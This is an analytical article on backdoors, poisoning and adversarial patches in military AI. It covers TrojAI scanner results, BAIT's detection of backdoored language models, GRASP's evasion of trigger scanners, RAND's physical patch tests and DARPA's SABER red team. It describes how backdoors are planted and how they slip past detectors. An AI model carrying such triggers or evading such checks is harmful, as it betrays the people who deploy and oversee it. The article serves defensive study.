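The scores apply to models much like the ones the teams had practised on. When NIST ran scanners from three of the image rounds on one another's models, some that did well in their own round did poorly on models from the others, although one group's later scanners also worked fairly well on models from earlier rounds. Combining scanners from different teams helped. In one round, a combination of 17 scanners from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148, while combinations from a single team averaged 0.08 to 0.23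 higher.

TrojAI researchers also tried their methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is mildly reassuring, but the methods could have missed a backdoor unlike those in the competitions.

### Triggers that inversion misses

A search for a small patch won't reconstruct a colour filter, which changes every pixel slightly. Newer methods such as FeatureRE look for the trigger's effect on the model's internal features, and can find some triggers of this kind. The search can also go wrong when several triggers lead to the same class, or when a trigger closely resembles ordinary image content.

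An attacker who knows that the buyer will use trigger inversion can prepare for it. One of TrojAI's teams developed GRASP, which changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger so that gradients no longer lead the scanner to it. In the team's tests, GRASP defeated gradient-based scanners without making the backdoor less effective or easier for other defences to stop.

Even a successful search may produce a patch that nobody can interpret. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute used image generators to turn reconstructed triggers into more natural pictures. In a competition, 100 people tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. They recognised a clownfish 92% of the time and a fork 85%, but an apple only 3%, which is worse than guessing. A reconstructed trigger that an analyst could recognise as, say, a unit marking would be much better evidence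 of sabotage than an unexplained blotch.

### Clean models that look backdoored

Ordinary training can leave a model with weak points that a scanner may mistake for planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these natural vulnerabilities. To find models that might have them, researchers at Johns Hopkins University took each team's best scanner and counted the clean models that at least half of these scanners flagged as backdoored. Such models made up 4 to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and 1 to 3% in the other three.

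As with AutoDetect, most alarms would be false when backdoors are rare. If a buyer checked 1,000 models and one had a backdoor, a majority vote with the same error rate would reject about 40 to 140 clean models.

The researchers then looked for settings that the misjudged models had in common, comparing them with 10,000 random groups of clean models. In one image round, only the strength of adversarial training stood out. This method trains a model on deliberately altered images so that it resists evasion, and most of the misjudged models had received the strongest version. A text round showed a similar link, and half of its misjudged models had also been trained on the same dataset, one of 11. If the link with adversarial training is causal, an army that trains its detectors to resist evasion may make them harder to check for backdoors.

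Reese and colleagues call the misjudged models "candidates" because the count shows only that the scanners were wrong about them. Many other clean models with the same settings passed, and the pattern did not appear in every round.

The Purdue researchers differ somewhat, writing that natural triggers are common in models without adversarial training and caused many false alarms in the second round. Yet at least half of the teams misjudged only two of that round's 72 clean models. The best scanners may already have filtered out most of these false alarms. Purdue's own filter, Ex-Ray, compares a reconstructed trigger with the features that normally distinguish the two classes and treats the trigger as natural if they largely match.

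A follow-up experiment tested whether clean models have weak points as serious as planted triggers. The Johns Hopkins researchers designed patches of various sizes to fool traffic sign classifiers from the September 2022 round. Large patches fooled clean and backdoored models alike. When the researchers designed small patches on the signs, similar in size to the planted triggers, they sometimes rediscovered a planted trigger by accident. Excluding those cases, no small patch succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

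This suggests that a scanner could tell the two apart by how often the reconstructed trigger works. But the experiment provides little evidence about the misjudged models, because its round had only one candidate among 108 clean models. The separation may also be less clear for object detectors. The Purdue team found that patches can fool clean detectors more than half of the time, while its reconstructions of planted triggers often worked only 50 to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also uses the detector's confidence in each changed box.

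### A football pitch on a military base

Natural vulnerabilities can also come from shortcuts, like the patches of ground in MSTAR. Reese and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that sorts overhead images by type of facility. Schools in its training data often have a football pitch and military bases rarely do, so the model learns to associate pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch on its base to make the model classify the base as a school, without tampering with the model or its data.

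The Johns Hopkins team proposed a way to measure such weaknesses. Take images of one class and compare the share of errors with a certain attribute, $p$, with the share without it, $p'$. Then divide the difference by the variation that chance would produce:

$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

Here $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of images in the two groups, and $p^*$ is the error rate for both groups combined. If the model misclassifies 45 of 100 bases with a pitch and 5 of 100 without one, then $p^* = 0.25$ and $S$ is about 6.5. For a single comparison, a value above 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the team takes the largest value over many attributes and classes, so one result slightly above 2 would be weak evidence.

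The calculation assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else that affects the model. If bases with pitches were also older and had different buildings, the buildings might be causing the errors. Testers also have to think of the pitch and label the images for it, so the method can only measure shortcuts they already suspect.

### Weaker backdoors

TrojAI normally included a backdoored model only if its trigger worked reliably, but an attacker may accept a less reliable trigger. If a trigger hides each tank from a detector 30% of the time, it will hide three tanks in a column of ten on average. Weaker backdoors may also need fewer poisoned samples and leave fainter traces.

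Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute tested existing scanners on models that NIST had left out because their backdoors were too weak. The first test used models that answer questions about a text. In the original round, a backdoored model had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how well the trigger worked. The weaker models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The scanners performed only slightly worse on them, with a median drop in AUROC of less than 0.05.

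The second test used large language models, and some scanners failed it. Four teams had perfect scores in the original round, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the triggers were weaker, those teams' results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. The test had only 12 models, so the exact scores are unreliable. Some of the weaker triggers may also still have worked most of the time, because any success rate below 95% counted as weaker.

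### The verdict on language models

The perfect scores came from backdoors with an obvious flaw. Text triggers are hard to reconstruct directly because words can't be changed gradually, as pixels can, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers. BAIT, Purdue's winning scanner, looks for the planted response instead.

A model that has learned to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence tends to complete that sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of the response to a set of ordinary prompts. If the model almost always continues with the same sentence, BAIT reports a backdoor. Its average AUROC was 0.98 in tests on 125 models, including three accessible only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

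In principle, this works less well when the response has no fixed wording. For later rounds, the test team trained models to answer the user's question correctly and then advertise a fictional product related to it. The models generated advertisements that weren't in their training data, so there was no single sentence to find.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models represent a "security crisis", and that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for them. Given BAIT's results, that seems too sweeping for simple backdoors. Their pessimism seems justified for subtler ones, such as triggers based on a topic or the course of a conversation. TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and the programme tested few of the newer attacks.

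### Removing a backdoor

A buyer who finds a backdoor can throw the model away, but a large model may be too expensive to replace. TrojAI therefore added rounds on backdoor removal late in the program. Removal might also let a buyer clean every model as a precaution, without first determining which ones are backdoored.

The programme judged each attempt by a measure called fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack that it eliminated by the share of normal accuracy that it kept:

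$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

If cleaning lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, fidelity is the share of ASR removed times the share of accuracy kept, or 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. For a clean model, only the share of accuracy kept counts.

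A simple approach is to prune weights to try to remove the backdoor. In tests by the contractor SRI on traffic sign classifiers, pruning had a fidelity of 0.52. It left the attack working 24% of the time and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. Selective Amnesia, from another team, first retrains the model on random labels to erase both its normal task and the backdoor. It then restores the normal task by retraining the model on a small set of correct examples.

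SRI's own method did best in its comparison, with a fidelity of 0.94 or 0.97 (the final report gives both figures). The method leaves the backdoor in place and adds a second network that corrects the model's internal signals as it runs. SRI trained this network on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and supplied 300 clean reference images, which is more than most buyers would have.

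Removal was much less successful for language models. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left the attack working 66% of the time. Another entry cut the attack's success rate to 41%, but the cleaned models scored only 25% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing.

Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be sure that nothing remains. The TrojAI judges knew each trigger, so they could measure whether it still worked. A buyer without that knowledge can't calculate fidelity and will notice only the accuracy lost in cleaning.

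The tone was more hopeful two years earlier. In IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), Reese, who managed the programme, said its partners were making great strides and proving that "this is not an unsolvable problem".

### After TrojAI

Some newer methods fit neither of TrojAI's two main approaches. In a 2026 test of 288 object detectors, Wang and colleagues found tampered models from the mix of classes in the models' raw predictions, without searching for a trigger or comparing weights.

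DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has set out a broader plan in *AI Forge*, an agenda for university researchers. The agenda comes from a joint effort with the US National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The effort will give universities access to leading models and computing power, and DARPA intends to update the agenda every six months. The agenda calls it "likely intractable" to guarantee the integrity of internet-scale training data and asks researchers to limit the damage instead.

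TrojAI mostly examined finished models, but DARPA also wants to change how developers train them. One goal is to prove a limit on how much any small part of the data can influence a model. The agenda doesn't prescribe a method, but a developer could split the data into 1,000 separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. An attacker who added 250 poisoned files could corrupt at most 250 votes. They couldn't change an answer that would otherwise win by more than 500 votes, because each corrupted vote narrows the margin by at most two. However, training 1,000 models is expensive, and each would learn from only a thousandth of the data.

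DARPA also wants tests that reveal a backdoor's effects even when nobody can find the poisoned data, and comparisons of a model's behaviour before and after each update. Updates are a particular concern for models that keep learning in the field. An enemy could feed such a model slightly misleading data for months, and the model would have to distinguish this from a real change in the enemy's equipment or tactics. DARPA nevertheless holds that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, because periodic retraining is often too slow for a changing battlefield. A scan before delivery, like those TrojAI developed, would not cover anything the model learned afterwards.

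## Attacks outside the laboratory: tyres on bombers, RAND's doubts and DARPA's field tests

TrojAI's scanners examined models on NIST's computers, and most attacks in the earlier experiments also took place on computers. The best-known wartime attempt to mislead machine vision used old tyres placed on bombers.

### Tyres on bombers

A satellite photograph taken on 28 August 2023 shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, an air base some 300 miles from the Ukrainian border, with tyres laid across its wings and the top of its fuselage. Tu-160 bombers at the base had them too, and later pictures show tyres on other types of aircraft, including a Su-34 combat jet. Ukraine had attacked the base many times with long-range drones, and some observers thought the tyres were meant to cushion the aircraft against further attacks.

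The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* favours another explanation, that the tyres were meant to stop missiles from recognising the aircraft. Some missiles carry an infrared camera and, near the end of their flight, compare its picture with stored images of possible targets. Ukraine had received two types of missile that do this, Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG, and had begun using a land-attack version of its own Neptune missile, reportedly with a similar seeker. Radio jamming doesn't affect a camera, so Russia had a reason to change how its aircraft looked to one.

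In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a public discussion, saying that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone presents this as official confirmation of Russia's motive, but Moore was speaking about computer vision models in general and gave no test result, named weapon or information from inside Russia. A seeker that matches stored pictures also isn't necessarily a trained detector, so tyres might disrupt one and not the other.

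No public evidence shows that a missile or drone has missed a bomber because of the tyres. Such evidence would be hard to get because it would require knowing what the seeker detected and how it would have responded to bare wings.

Moore was more interested in how quickly an army can respond. A user who notices the tyres should be able to label some new pictures and retrain the model. If that takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again. Russia has varied its methods. It painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to draw missiles to the wrong spot, and a submarine silhouette with a fake sail appeared at a naval base.

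### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), recounts a DARPA test in which US Marines evaded a detection system with even less equipment. Engineers spent six days training the system on Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day they placed it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to touch it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

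Scharre heard this anecdote from a DARPA official, and it is not a published experiment. Eight successes out of eight are still informative, because if the system had caught even 30% of such attempts, the chance of all eight Marines getting through would have been about 6%.

The Marines needed to know only that the model detected people. Its training pictures showed people walking upright, so a rolling person or a moving box differed from what it was trained on, as the overhead view of missiles did for the Air Force's recogniser. Anyone watching the video would have wondered about a box crossing the road by itself, so these disguises work only where nobody looks at a scene unless the detector raises an alert. Armies with more video than their analysts can watch intend to use detectors this way.

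### What a computed patch needs

Researchers usually study a more refined method, the optimised adversarial patch. Its designer starts with a random pattern, pastes it into many pictures of the target, checks the detector's score, and changes the pattern's pixels to push the score down. A pattern that works at one size and angle often fails at others, so the designer also varies these during the search:

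$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\,s\big(A(x,\,t(\delta))\big)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $t$ is a random change in its size, angle or lighting, $A$ pastes the changed patch into picture $x$, and $s$ is the detector's score for the target. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pictures and changes. The designer needs the detector itself, or a substitute that behaves like it, to calculate which pixels to adjust.

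A computed patch depends on fine detail that the camera has to resolve. If a patch one metre wide spans 60 pixels at a distance of 30 metres, it spans 20 at 90 metres and 6 at 300. A patch on a flat roof also appears squashed to about a quarter of its length when the camera is 15° above the horizon. Tyres spread over a bomber's wings alter a shape some 50 metres across, so they can affect a picture in which a printed patch would be a coloured dot.

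Light and weather also make attacks harder. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for bids for a test programme, lists the angle to the sensor, ambient lighting, weather and glare among the conditions that can interfere with a patch outdoors. A pattern printed in ordinary ink may also be invisible to a thermal camera, and it has no effect on radar.

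### RAND's Jeep in the desert

In 2022 the research organisation RAND published the most thorough public study of what these obstacles mean for an army. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues conclude in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. The team includes Lohn, who wrote the primers *Hacking AI* and *Poison in the Well*.

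They built the study around an imagined contest. The United States ("Blue") uses cameras, radar and intercepted communications to look for a valuable asset belonging to an enemy ("Red"). Models process the data, another program combines their findings, and people review only the positive ones. Red wants Blue to miss the asset. The team assumed that Red can't get into Blue's networks, partly because an intruder could do worse things there than alter a few pixels. Red therefore has to change the scene or its own transmissions.

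The researchers first measured how much Red needs to know about a classifier to attack it. They trained a small image classifier that labelled 73% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, then attacked it with pictures altered using other models that resembled it to different degrees.

| What the attacker has | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
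| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy barely helped, since an attacker who had to collect new data and guessed the model's design wrong still did almost as much damage as one with a stolen copy. RAND still advises the Pentagon to protect its model parameters and training data, because an attacker must spend time and money to make up for each missing piece. The team suspects that CIFAR-10 made the uninformed attacker look too effective, because its pictures are so alike that a substitute model comes out close to the original. A secret collection of radar images would be much harder to imitate. The attacker in this test could also edit every pixel, which Red can't do in the field.

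In the second experiment, which was physical, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property in the high desert while a professional photographer filmed it with a drone from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They designed the patches with full knowledge of three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead pictures.

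The patches had cut detection to nearly zero in digital tests, but in the desert they had only some effect, and only at low altitude. At 100 feet (30 metres), for example, a detector that had drawn one box around the whole Jeep split it into two objects. Above about that height, the camera could no longer make out the pattern clearly and the effect disappeared.

RAND extrapolates that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work against distant surveillance. A patch that size could not be used on moving vehicles, and an army is unlikely to keep repainting one that the enemy can learn to recognise within days. However, the estimate depends on the camera, because the patch's effect depends on how many pixels it takes up in the image. A stronger lens puts more pixels on both the vehicle and the patch. An army that wants to defeat patches should therefore prefer detectors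 that recognise vehicles from very few pixels, as RAND also advises.

RAND also argues that a good program could track a vehicle on video even if a patch hid it in 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still see the vehicle in 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 frames a second, or about once every 3.3 seconds. The team acknowledges that this assumes errors in different frames are independent. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If it works or fails for ten seconds at a stretch, a 99% success rate means the detector sees the vehicle for ten seconds about every 17 minutes.

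The desert test also used only one vehicle at one site. For the physical patches, RAND reports examples and a cut-off height but no success rates. None of the detectors had a class for Jeeps, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. The cut-off height is still plausible because it follows from the optics.

### Crude methods against radar and speech

For radar, Zhang and colleagues simulated metal corner reflectors one foot wide. A reflector at the centre of each vehicle lowered a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32, but reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored the score to 56. Red would have gained a temporary advantage, but the reflectors would also have marked its vehicles with bright spots that ordinary software can find.

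That defence works only if Blue has already seen the trick. The more elaborate layouts that Lemeire and colleagues simulated in 2025 can be varied, and a detector trained on one might fail on another. RAND is right that retraining takes little effort once the examples exist. It estimates that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and a software update takes hours. But an attack that hides something produces no alert to investigate, and RAND calls the time needed to notice an attack "highly variable" because it depends on luck and on how often people check.

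The speech experiment compared a sophisticated attack with simple ones. A program that identifies Mandarin speakers by their voices was right 82% of the time. An optimised disturbance that people can't hear lowered this to 70%. Adding static lowered it to 56%, and reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. Cutting the sampling rate by only 10% had a large effect, and listeners didn't notice the change. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the optimised attack came from a method for fooling transcription, not speaker identification. But like the Marines' experience, it suggests that the easiest way to defeat a model may be to find an ordinary condition that its developers overlooked.

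RAND is less dismissive of attacks on speech systems than of attacks on image systems. It cites a newer attack, FAKEBOB, that needs no knowledge of the model's internals and succeeded 70–100% of the time when played through the air, though in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

### Combining sensors

RAND's main remedy is to combine several kinds of sensor, since no known attack fools a camera, a radar and a radio receiver at once. It warns against settling disagreements between sensors by majority vote, citing an Uber test car that hit and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Two of the three failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a vote would have given the wrong answer.

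The software made things worse by erasing its record of the pedestrian's earlier movements each time it changed her classification, which it did at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. This left it with too little history to predict that the pedestrian's path would cross the vehicle's. RAND recommends keeping a running model of every object in the area and updating it regardless of the object's latest label.

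Nobody attacked the Uber car, but the accident suggests an easier goal for an attacker than hiding a vehicle from the detector. If a system discards an object's track whenever its label changes, a patch only has to make the label keep changing.

### Does the finding still hold, and does it cover poisoning?

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) described an earlier physical test that makes patches look more useful than RAND's assessment does. They put printed patches on and beside real cars and found that the patches significantly reduced a detector's performance on overhead images. The researchers consider such patches a real threat to the analysis of satellite images, but they agree with RAND about the obstacles, naming lighting, weather, the seasons and distance. Their results could be consistent with the Jeep test if the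 patches were large enough in the images.

The war in Ukraine has also made shorter distances matter. RAND had in mind aircraft and satellites that watch from far away, but small attack drones approach to within 30 metres of their targets, where RAND's patches did have an effect. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers that distance in 1.5 seconds. A patch that worked only at that range would have to disrupt a system that had probably been following the vehicle for some time. It is not known whether a patch could do this, and the desert test didn't address it.

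RAND's conclusion covers only hiding objects from an already trained model. The team left decoys for later work, although they may suit an army better. A false target doesn't have to work from every angle, and many of them could overwhelm the people who review detections. The study did not test poisoning either, and its arguments apply only partly to such attacks.

The argument from image size is weaker for poisoning, which doesn't need the fine detail that evasion patches usually rely on. A poisoner can choose a large, plain object as the trigger and train the detector to respond to it at many sizes and angles. The T-shirt in *TransCAB* worked reliably on video of people wearing it, although Dunnett and colleagues found physical triggers less dependable than ones edited into images.

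RAND's point about access is also weaker for poisoning. An intruder in Blue's network might well have more useful things to do than relabel tanks, but poisoning doesn't require an intrusion. A contractor already has the data, and the owner of a website that supplies training data doesn't need access to the network. RAND's answer to a patch that Blue has discovered is to retrain the detector, but retraining can preserve the effect of poisoning because the poisoned examples are in the data Blue would use. The poisoner still has to get enough examples into that data, and the desert test can't measure how hard that is.

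### From GARD to SABER

DARPA has funded research on these attacks since 2019, when it started GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to look for defences that would hold against whole families of attacks instead of one attack at a time. Its contractors released public tools for testing such defences, including Armory, a platform for running attacks against them, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places.

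GARD did not establish how well such attacks would work against complete military systems. DARPA's *SABER*, the web page of the successor programme, states that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings and that the risks therefore remain largely unknown. The programme's call for bids treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on what attackers can achieve, since researchers usually had perfect control of the input and full access to the model. This is reasonable for computed patches, but detectors can fail worse than those results suggest, as when Marines used a box to get past one.

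SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy to expose weaknesses. The programme's manager, Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work has concentrated too much on the model. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the process that trains and delivers new versions.

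In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) presented the programme's formal hypothesis to potential bidders. The hypothesis is that a red team with the latest physical, cyber, electronic warfare and adversarial AI techniques can assess battlefield systems more effectively than a team without them. Because this is a claim about testers, SABER could confirm it without settling whether the vehicles are safe to use.

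### The vehicle and the drone

The programme has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. The first experiment uses only existing techniques and sets the baseline.

| | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Camera, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Camera, thermal |
| Red team's aim | Lower its average speed | Make its reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
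| Programme months | 5–13 | 14–22 |

The red team may attack any part of the system that feeds or runs the AI. It can steal the model's weights or tamper with a sensor so that the vehicle misreads the terrain, but it can't take over the steering directly, because that would be an ordinary cyberattack.

According to the call for bids, the team will receive no passwords, model weights or ready-made backdoors beforehand. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare four levels of access. In "white-box" tests the attackers know the model completely, in "gray-box" tests they know part of it, and in "black-box" tests they can't see inside it. DARPA also lists "hidden-box" tests, in which the attackers presumably can't even send the model inputs and observe its answers. This comparison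 could be the most useful part of SABER, because it would repeat RAND's CIFAR-10 experiment on real military systems.

SABER also covers poisoning. In one of DARPA's examples, an attacker gets into the store of training data and makes a model fail in one environment while it still performs well on test ranges. Bastian's diagram of weak points includes manipulating the surroundings to poison the training data, which an army could do without entering any network. DARPA says it will test poisoned data pipelines but doesn't guarantee that the defending team will train on whatever the attackers plant. This makes the test more realistic, because real attackers can't be sure that their poisoned data will be used.

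DARPA scores the red team with a single number:

$$\mathrm{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. A higher score means a better attack. DARPA expects the score to rise 10%, 20% and 40% above the baseline in the later experiments.

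Suppose the three weights are equal and the baseline attack halves the vehicle's speed ($P = 0.5$), with $T = 0.4$ and $C = 0.3$. The score is 1/0.4 = 2.5. If the team then halves the time and cost, the score rises to about 3.5, which meets the 40% target even though the vehicle goes no slower than before. Cheaper and faster attacks matter in a war, but a commander could not judge how vulnerable the vehicle is from a reported 40% improvement without knowing $P$.

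### Contracts, and no public results

The contractors started work in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports February awards of $3.9 million to BAE Systems and $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin. The headline is misleading, since DARPA told bidders that SABER's purpose is to assess vulnerabilities, not to defend against them, although the red team will share what it learns with the developers. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. It leads the work on physical attacks and will take part in the field tests.

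BAE's contract runs from February 2026 to the end of January 2028, according to HigherGov, which tracks government contracts. If DARPA counts its 24 months from that start date, the ground vehicle exercise began in June 2026 and the drone exercise will begin in March 2027. Kitware's later start may mean the schedule has slipped.

DARPA has published no results, and the public may never learn how the vehicles performed. Participants in the exercises need a secret clearance and DARPA must approve every publication, so the lack of published results isn't evidence of success or failure.

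The ground vehicle is probably a product of RACER, another DARPA programme. A bidder assumed so in a question, and DARPA answered without correcting the assumption. RACER developed software that can drive any suitably equipped off-road vehicle without GPS or prepared maps (Daigle, 2026, *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint*). In an exercise at Fort Knox, Kentucky, four RACER vehicles searched for simulated enemy forces. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that the vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but a human operator had to approve any shot.

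This was a demonstration of RACER, not a SABER test, but it shows how a deceived detector would cause harm. The operator can veto a false target, but if tyres or a patch hide a real one, the operator receives no request for approval and the vehicles may drive into an ambush.

### Attack or malfunction?

When a detector fails in the field, its owners may not know why. The Air Force recogniser and the Uber car both failed badly though no one had attacked them. *Adversarial artificial intelligence: Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a September 2026 RAND Europe study commissioned by Britain's foreign ministry, examines what could happen if a government mistakes such a malfunction for an attack, or vice versa.

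Strategic stability roughly means that rival powers have little reason to start or escalate a war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that much of the growing literature on AI and stability concentrates on nuclear forces and on risks such as miscalculation by machines, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled war. According to RAND Europe, this research mostly assumes that the AI works and pays little attention to an enemy who disrupts it.

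Some invented numbers illustrate the concern. Suppose that bad weather, worn sensors and unfamiliar vehicles ruin a detector's performance on one night in 20, and that an enemy does so on one night in 400. An officer who knew these rates would put the chance that an attack caused a given bad night at one in 21. Another officer, expecting an attack in a crisis, might assume that the enemy interferes as often as ordinary problems occur, and would put the chance at one in two after seeing the same missing detections. A real army would have trouble estimating its own rates, because it would have to know which past failures were attacks.

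Even when the owners are sure that someone attacked, they may not know who. RAND Europe points out that the techniques are increasingly available to groups other than states, so there are more suspects. It also warns about command systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attack meant to blind the conventional side could also disrupt the nuclear side, and the victim might mistake it for the start of a nuclear strike.

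RAND Europe also argues that the mere belief that a country's AI is vulnerable weakens its credibility with enemies and allies. Conti, the Army lawyer who favours covert poisoning, sees such doubt as an advantage, but a government that no longer trusts its warning systems could become more nervous.

The Atlantic Council's report on NATO disagrees with this less than it appears to. It holds that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability, but that claim is about the type of weakness, compared with existing cyber risks. The report too warns that complex AI systems will have accidents that are difficult to tell apart from foreign interference. RAND Europe mainly considers what governments would do in that uncertainty.

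The claim that these attacks are not new in kind is still debatable. Spies have long fed false information to their enemies, and saboteurs have tampered with equipment. A learned backdoor combines the two, but it is unusual even for software because there is no faulty line of code for an investigator to find, which makes an attack harder to prove.

RAND Europe analysed five scenarios, and the Atlantic Council used expert interviews, a closed workshop in Washington and its own scenarios. Neither study was based on real attacks. The Atlantic Council's experts thought an enemy would most likely blind the sensors on surveillance platforms, spread misinformation to confuse the algorithms, damage undersea cables or spy on suppliers' laboratories. They considered people the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of data and algorithms. These judgements can't show how often attacks will happen,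 but they match RAND's earlier finding that simple methods often work better than sophisticated ones.

The two studies give partly conflicting advice. The Atlantic Council wants NATO to keep its sensitive AI systems opaque so that adversaries can't work out how to attack them. RAND Europe wants governments to share information about incidents with allies, investigate serious ones, and agree on red lines and communication channels with rivals. A government could keep its models secret and still use such a channel to ask a rival about a suspicious failure, but to be convincing it might have to reveal which system failed and how, and the rival would then learn which attack works.
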